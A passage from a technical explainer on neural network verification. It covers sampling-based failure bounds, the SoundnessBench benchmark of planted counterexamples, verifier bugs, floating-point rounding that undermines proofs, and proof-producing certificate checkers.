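The distribution is less informative when timeouts or memory failures have widened more of the brackets. The table gives the share of widened brackets for test images on some of the networks, along with the average bracket width. Bosman and colleagues tried radii 0.002 apart for digits and about 0.004 apart for traffic signs, so the average width can't be much smaller than those spacings.

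| Network | Training | Images with a widened bracket | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | standard | 4.9% | 0.002 |
| Digits, fully connected | adversarial (PGD) | 35.1% | 0.003 |
| Digits, convolutional | standard | 78% | 0.016 |
| Digits, convolutional | adversarial (PGD) | 100% | 0.036 |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | standard | 62.9% | 0.010 |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | adversarial (PGD) | 84.6% | 0.029 |

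Queries are hardest near the true limit, where the region is almost too large to be safe, so the verifier tends to time out on exactly the queries the search needs settled. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, it could not settle any query for 61.7% of the images, so those images have no bracket.

For 11 of the 12 digit classifiers with standard training, a statistical test found no evidence against a log-normal distribution, a bell curve with a long right tail. Bosman and colleagues suggest that a modest sample of images could therefore describe a network's robustness on similar images. But many of the adversarially trained networks did not fit this distribution, so it is worth checking the fit before relying on it.

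### How much of the region can fail

Another option is to bound the share of the region where the property fails. A branch-and-bound run that splits the inputs gives such a bound even if it times out, because any failing inputs must be in the pieces that are still open. After the first split on the k = 6 network, 80% of the region was closed, so the property could fail on at most 20% of it.

More splitting narrows this range. Suppose the verifier proves the property from −1 to 0.68 and from 0.72 to 1. That leaves only 0.04 of the region's total length of 2, so at most 2% of the region fails. If an *upper* bound on the margin is zero or less throughout a piece, every input there fails. This is the case from 0.69 to 0.71, so at least 1% of the region fails. The exact share is one sixtieth, or about 1.7%. The method described earlier for bounding violations of an ACAS Xu property works this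 way.

Such bounds mean something if inputs really arrive at random and spread evenly over the region. (For any other distribution, the verifier has to weight each piece by the probability of an input landing in it.) They suit networks with few inputs. For a digit image with 784 pixels, shrinking ε from 0.1 to 0.099 leaves

0.99⁷⁸⁴ ≈ 0.0004

of the original volume. A proof of robustness at 0.099 would cover nearly every perturbation that matters to a user but only 0.04% of the region.

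### What clean samples show

Sampling can bound the failing share for a network of any size, though only with a stated confidence. Draw n inputs independently at random and run the network on each. Any that break the property are counterexamples, which settles the query. If none do, let p be the unknown probability that a random input fails. Each draw passes with probability 1 − p, so all n pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were larger than some value α, this would be less than (1 − α)ⁿ. Setting

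(1 − α)ⁿ = β

gives

α = 1 − β^(1/n).

With p above α, a clean run would have had a probability below β. The usual way to state the result is that at most a fraction α of inputs fail, with confidence 1 − β. For n = 1,000 and β = 0.05,

α = 1 − 0.05^(1/1,000) ≈ 0.003,

or 0.3%. At 95% confidence, α is roughly 3/n, so 10,000 clean samples give 0.03%. Extra confidence is cheaper than a smaller α. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9999% for the same 0.3% takes about 4,600 samples instead of 1,000.

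The formula is valid only for independent draws from the distribution the claim is about. It does not apply to the end points of a PGD run or to the evenly spread points that SobolBox uses. It is also invalid if the test is repeated with new random seeds until a run finds no counterexample. With many queries, the confidence has to cover all of them together. Setting β to 0.05/200 for each of 200 claims is enough to be 95% sure of all of them at once, and it raises α from 0.3% to about 0.8% for 1,000 samples.

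This kind of bound may be enough if the disturbance is random, like sensor noise, and an occasional failure is acceptable. It doesn't establish whether a counterexample exists. In the five-input example from the random sampling discussion, about one input in 778 million violated the property. A thousand samples would almost certainly all pass, and the claim that at most 0.3% of inputs fail would be true, even though the property does not hold.

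An attacker chooses inputs deliberately rather than at random. Suppose a digit classifier's margin is 100 at the original image and changes linearly with the pixels, and each of the 784 pixels can raise or lower it by at most 1. If every pixel moves at random within its range, most of the changes cancel out. The margin typically shifts by about 16, and its chance of falling to zero is about three in ten billion. An attacker who moves every pixel in the harmful direction can lower the margin by 784, so they need only 13% of the allowed change to reach zero.

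Real networks are not linear, but Marro and Lombardi's comparison of random noise with PGD showed a large gap for them too.

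## When a finished proof is wrong

A sampled bound, like a failed search, leaves the query undecided. A "holds" verdict from a complete verifier usually settles it, but the verdict can be false. The verifier may have a bug, or its proof may be correct for the network as a mathematical function but not for the program that runs it, because computers round their results.

### Planted counterexamples

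A false "holds" is hard to detect because only a counterexample can contradict it. In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported "holds" for every query in a benchmark of vision transformers. The benchmark's proposers had removed queries that an attack could refute, and no other tool found a counterexample. Zhou and colleagues recount that the result later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver that Marabou used.

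They created SoundnessBench to expose errors of this kind. It has 26 small networks with nine different architectures, which sort random lists of 10 to 75 numbers into two classes. For each network, Zhou and colleagues chose ten inputs and, for each one, a point near a corner of the surrounding box where they wanted a counterexample. They then trained the network with two aims:

- It should give the wrong answer at every planted point, but only by a small margin. A larger margin would make the counterexample easier to find.
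- It should give the right answer at the other points in the boxes. During training, they repeatedly attacked the network with PGD and taught it to classify the points that PGD found correctly.

The benchmark keeps a planted counterexample only if the trained network misclassifies it and neither AutoAttack nor a PGD search with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each finds any counterexample in the box. Of the 260 planted points, 206 passed this filter. The benchmark also includes 260 queries without planted counterexamples, so developers cannot assume that every property is false.

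The surviving counterexamples lie very close to the decision boundary. On one network with ε = 0.5, changing each input by about 0.0003 was enough on average to restore the correct answer.

Zhou and colleagues then gave four verifiers 100 seconds per query, testing some of them in two versions or settings. The counts below follow from their published percentages:

| Verifier | False "holds" verdicts | Networks affected |
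|---|---|---|
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | tanh network, vision transformers |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting activations | 10 | average pooling |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting inputs | 7 | average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting activations | 10 | average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting inputs | 4 | average pooling |
| PyRAT | 0 | none |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | none |

PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou do not support the transformers, so they were tested on only 186 of the 206 planted counterexamples. The bugs appeared only with less common components. No verifier made a false claim about the fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks without pooling, which contain 137 of the planted counterexamples.

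All the false claims by α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from auto_LiRPA, a library that both use to compute bounds. An average-pooling layer slides a window across its input and outputs the mean of each window. If the input is 0, 0, 9, 9 and a window of three numbers moves one place at a time, the layer outputs 3 and 6. The library was written as if a window always moves by its own width, in which case this layer would output only 3. For networks where the window moved differently, the library returned wrong bounds without warning. Its developers fixed the bug after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases. The cause of Marabou's errors remains unknown, though its developers suspect the connection to Gurobi's quadratic solver.

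α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT returned wrong answers on the same ten queries when they split activations. Checking one tool against the other would not have exposed these errors. A second verifier is therefore a better check if it shares little code with the first.

### Sums that depend on order

Even a verifier without bugs can be wrong about the deployed network, because of rounding. Networks often run in single precision, which stores numbers to 24 significant binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. Single precision can represent every whole number up to 16,777,216 but not 16,777,217, which the computer normally rounds back to 16,777,216. As a result,

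(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0

(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1.

In exact arithmetic, both sums are 1. Double precision also gives 1 for both, but has the same problem with numbers above about nine quadrillion.

Each unit in a network may add up hundreds of products, and ONNX, the competition's file format for networks, does not necessarily fix the order in which they are added. The order can depend on the processor, the software library and how many inputs the program handles at once. On some systems it varies from run to run. The same file can therefore produce slightly different outputs on different machines.

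These differences are usually tiny. The smallest margin of the k = 4 network is 0.1, more than 20 million times the largest error from rounding a number of that size. But some properties have no room for even a tiny error. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* gives the example of SoftSign, a function that some networks use instead of ReLU:

SoftSign(x) = x / (1 + |x|)

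A proof that SoftSign, x / (1 + |x|), never decreases as x increases is correct for the mathematical function but wrong for a program that computes it in single precision. In the program, SoftSign(15) is 0.9375, but SoftSign(15.00000286) is about 0.93749994. Adding 1 to the second input gives a denominator just above 16, where single-precision numbers are twice as far apart as they are just below 16. The computer rounds the denominator up by enough to bring the result below 0.9375.

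Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the network's exact output, and practically sound if they contain every output the deployed program can produce. They prove that a theoretically sound verifier may not be practically sound. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic would not help, because the proof would still apply to the exact network rather than the deployed program. Researchers have also built networks that deceive verifiers. Szász and colleagues tested ten verifier configurations on their own deceptive networks, and none detected all of them.

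### Counterexamples that work on only one machine

The rounding problem affected "violated" verdicts in the 2025 competition. Each team chose one of three types of cloud computer, two of which had a graphics processor. The organisers reran the tools' counterexamples with onnxruntime, a standard program for running networks, and ignored the outputs the tools had reported. Some counterexamples violated the property on one machine but not on another, which Kaulen and colleagues had not seen in earlier competitions.

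This is why the organisers added the second scoring described earlier, with its allowance of 0.000001. Excluding SobolBox's results, the number marked incorrect rose from 7 to 58.

The second scoring can also count a true claim as false. Suppose the smallest exact margin in a region is 0.0000004. The property holds for the exact network, so a verifier that reports "holds" is correct. But another tool can submit the input with that margin, and the organisers will accept it as a counterexample. If some machine rounds the margin to zero or less, the property fails on that machine, and both tools are correct about different versions of the network. The organisers have not decided how to handle such cases, and they suggest looking for counterexamples that work on every machine.

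### Verifying the program instead

One way to close the gap is to verify the code that runs the network, including the order and rounding of every operation. Tools for checking ordinary software can in principle do this. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* tested eight of them on 912 C programs, ranging from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. The property being checked holds in 450 of the programs. Each tool had 900 seconds of processor time per program.

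| Verifier | Correct verdicts | False "holds" | False "violated" | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 0 | 121 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 0 | 82 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 10 | 0 | 853 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 0 | 12 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 | 903 |

On average, the tools gave correct verdicts on about 11% of the programs, wrong verdicts on about 3%, and no verdict on the rest. Most wrong verdicts were false alarms. Across all eight tools, 29% of "violated" verdicts were wrong, compared with 4% of "holds" verdicts. Many false alarms occurred in programs that call standard mathematical functions such as the exponential, whose code the verifiers did not have. Supplying that code from one public library removed nearly all of CBMC's and Pinaka's errors on these programs.

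Whole networks were much harder to verify than their parts. The average tool gave correct verdicts for 42% of the single-layer programs, but for less than 10% in every group of complete networks. On the largest group, 296 programs based on competition queries about control tasks, the average was 3%. Software verifiers therefore cannot yet replace tools such as α,β-CROWN for networks of a useful size. They can still check individual layers and functions, and these checks reveal the problem with SoftSign.

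### Testing verifiers on known answers

SoundnessBench and the software benchmark both test verifiers on queries with known answers, so they can expose a false verdict even if no other tool finds a counterexample. The competition's benchmark of logical formulas works the same way.

Such tests exposed a mistake in one of ESBMC's proof methods, which its developers hadn't noticed until they ran the first version of the software benchmark. On the current version of the benchmark, the faulty release gives 295 wrong verdicts and the 2024 release gives none. The 2025 release solved 231 programs, up from 162, but made ten new errors. The 2026 release made no errors but solved only 114 programs. Developers therefore need to repeat the tests after every major change, and users should check which release produced a result.

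A verifier can pass these tests with a serious fault. To measure how sensitive SoundnessBench is, Zhou and colleagues deliberately introduced faults into α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. In one experiment, the verifiers randomly discarded some of the new pieces in each round of branch and bound, as if they had proved them. On the four networks tested, a false "holds" appeared only when they discarded at least 38% of the pieces. In another, the researchers made the verifiers' bounds too narrow, and had to shrink them by at least 26% before a false verdict appeared.

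Rerunning a counterexample is a more direct check, but only of a "violated" verdict. This works best on the machine and software that the network will use, because a property that fails there has failed for the user, even if it holds for the exact network. When the software benchmark's developers translated competition networks into C, they reran known counterexamples for 208 violated queries. For two queries, none of the counterexamples still worked, so the developers dropped both queries from the benchmark.

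### Rounding outwards

Verifiers can guard against their own rounding errors by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. For example, in single precision, 16,777,216 + 1 becomes the interval from 16,777,216 to 16,777,218, whose endpoints are the nearest representable numbers on either side of the exact sum. Subtracting 16,777,216 leaves the interval from 0 to 2, which contains both the exact answer, 1, and the 0 that a computer would produce by adding in this order.

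If the verifier does the subtraction first, however, every step is exact and the interval contains only 1. This bound is correct for the exact sum but misses the 0 that a machine using the other order would produce. Szász and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic with outward rounding always contains the exact result, and that it also contains the deployed result if the program always uses the same order and the verifier follows it. Otherwise, the deployed result can fall outside the interval, as in this example.

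A verifier could try to find the order of operations that produces the lowest possible output. Szász and colleagues show that simple rules, such as adding the largest numbers first, do not always find it, and they suspect the problem is NP-hard. They expect practically sound verifiers to need strong assumptions about the deployed system, such as a fixed order of operations. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic, which spaces numbers evenly and can keep rounding error within a known limit.

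An engineer who knows how much rounding can change the margin can also ask for a stronger proof. If the deployed margin never differs from the exact one by more than τ, then proving

h(x) > τ for every x in the region

guarantees that the deployed margin is positive too. The k = 4 network passes this test for any τ below 0.1. The stronger query can take longer, and it fails on networks whose smallest margin lies between zero and τ. The proof also depends on τ being a true limit, which the engineer has to establish for the actual hardware and software.

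### Proofs that another program can check

The bugs in auto_LiRPA and ESBMC led to false verdicts because users had to trust a large program. A proof-producing verifier outputs a proof with each verdict, which a much smaller program can check. Bugs in the verifier then don't lead users to accept false verdicts, as long as the checker rejects faulty proofs.

The k = 4 network from the earlier sections has a short proof of this kind. Consider the piece where the first unit is active and the second is not. The second unit is inactive only if

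x ≤ 0.7,

and a counterexample in this piece would need

2.9 − 4x ≤ 0.

Multiplying the first inequality by 4 and adding the second gives 2.9 ≤ 2.8, which is false, so the piece contains no counterexample. The multipliers 4 and 1 are the whole certificate for this piece. The 4 is also the value of β that closed the piece in the explanation of β-CROWN. The verifier may need a lot of computation to find such multipliers, but the checker only has to multiply, add and compare.

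In general, a piece gives a list of linear constraints, written Ax ≤ b. A Farkas certificate is a list of multipliers λ, none of them negative, with

λᵀA = 0 and λᵀb < 0.

The weighted sum of the constraints then says that zero is at most a negative number, so no x can satisfy them all.

For the whole k = 4 query, the checker needs a certificate for each of the four pieces and must confirm that together the pieces cover the region. It would detect even one missing piece, whereas the damaged verifiers in the SoundnessBench experiments could discard a third of their pieces without being detected. The checker must also confirm every other fact the proof uses, for example that the second unit cannot become active when x is at most 0.6.

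*Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) describes a certificate format in which all numbers are exact fractions, so rounding cannot affect the check. Any solver can use the format, including an untrusted one. According to *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025), the time to check one certificate grows in proportion to the number of nonzero entries in A and the length of the fractions.

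The total checking time also depends on the number of pieces. Suppose a proof has 100,000 pieces, each with a million nonzero entries in A. The checker must then do about 100 billion multiplications with exact fractions, which takes nearly three hours on one processor core at ten million per second, though many cores could share the pieces. For harder queries, the proof may be too large to store. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the number of splits in a proof from Marabou can grow exponentially with the number of units, so even a small network's proof may need a lot of memory.

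*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* shortens Marabou's proofs by removing intermediate results that the final proof does not need. The extra work slows the verifier, but the shorter proof takes less time to check. The paper leaves checking the proofs of lemmas that narrow a unit's range for future work. Until the checker covers these lemmas, users have to trust Marabou for them.

Zhou and colleagues note that existing proof-producing methods depend on a particular verifier and cannot check results from most others. Kaulen and colleagues cite several recent papers on proof generation, including one by NeuralSAT's developers, but the competition still did not require proofs in 2026.

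A checked proof still depends on how the network was translated into constraints. If the checker had been built on the same assumption about pooling windows as auto_LiRPA, it would have accepted a correct proof about the wrong network. A proof checked with exact fractions also applies only to the network computed without rounding, so a guarantee for the deployed program must account for its rounding as well.

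### Why a fallible proof is still better than a failed search

Even the best verifiers have made false claims, so a "holds" verdict, like a failed attack by a good team, is strong evidence that can still be wrong. For a new tool on an unusual network, the verdict may be no better than the failed attack. Marabou's perfect result on the transformers was weaker evidence than a careful attack, and nobody could tell that from the result alone.

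The difference lies in what each result claims. A proof makes a claim about every input in the region, under assumptions that someone else can examine:

- The query describes the right network, region and property.
- The verifier, or the checker, treats every layer correctly.
- Rounding on the deployed machine cannot make the margin zero or negative.

A search that finds no counterexample may have missed one among the inputs it did not try, even if its code is correct and its assumptions are true. Auditing the search can show that it was thorough, but cannot make it a proof.

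SoundnessBench is an extreme case, because strong attacks failed on all 206 of its planted counterexamples. Counting those failures as passes would be wrong every time, while α,β-CROWN was wrong on at most ten. This comparison of error rates is unfair, because Zhou and colleagues deliberately chose queries on which attacks fail. The competition and the digit classifiers are more typical. In the competition's regular track in 2025, nobody produced a valid counterexample to any of α,β-CROWN's 1,493 "holds" verdicts, though some could still be false. On the digit classifiers that Tjeng and colleagues checked completely, up to 16% of PGD's passes were wrong.

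A faulty proof is also easier to repair than a failed search. Once the developers had found the pooling bug, users could tell that it might affect only earlier verdicts for networks whose pooling stride differs from the window width. They could rerun those queries and keep the other results. When someone publishes a better attack, evaluators have no similar way to tell which earlier failed searches missed a counterexample, so they have to repeat them all.

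Attacking a network is still worthwhile after a verifier has reported "holds". A short search takes little compute, and a counterexample that breaks the property on the deployed machine overrides any proof. Developers also learn from it that the verifier has a bug or that one of the assumptions is false.
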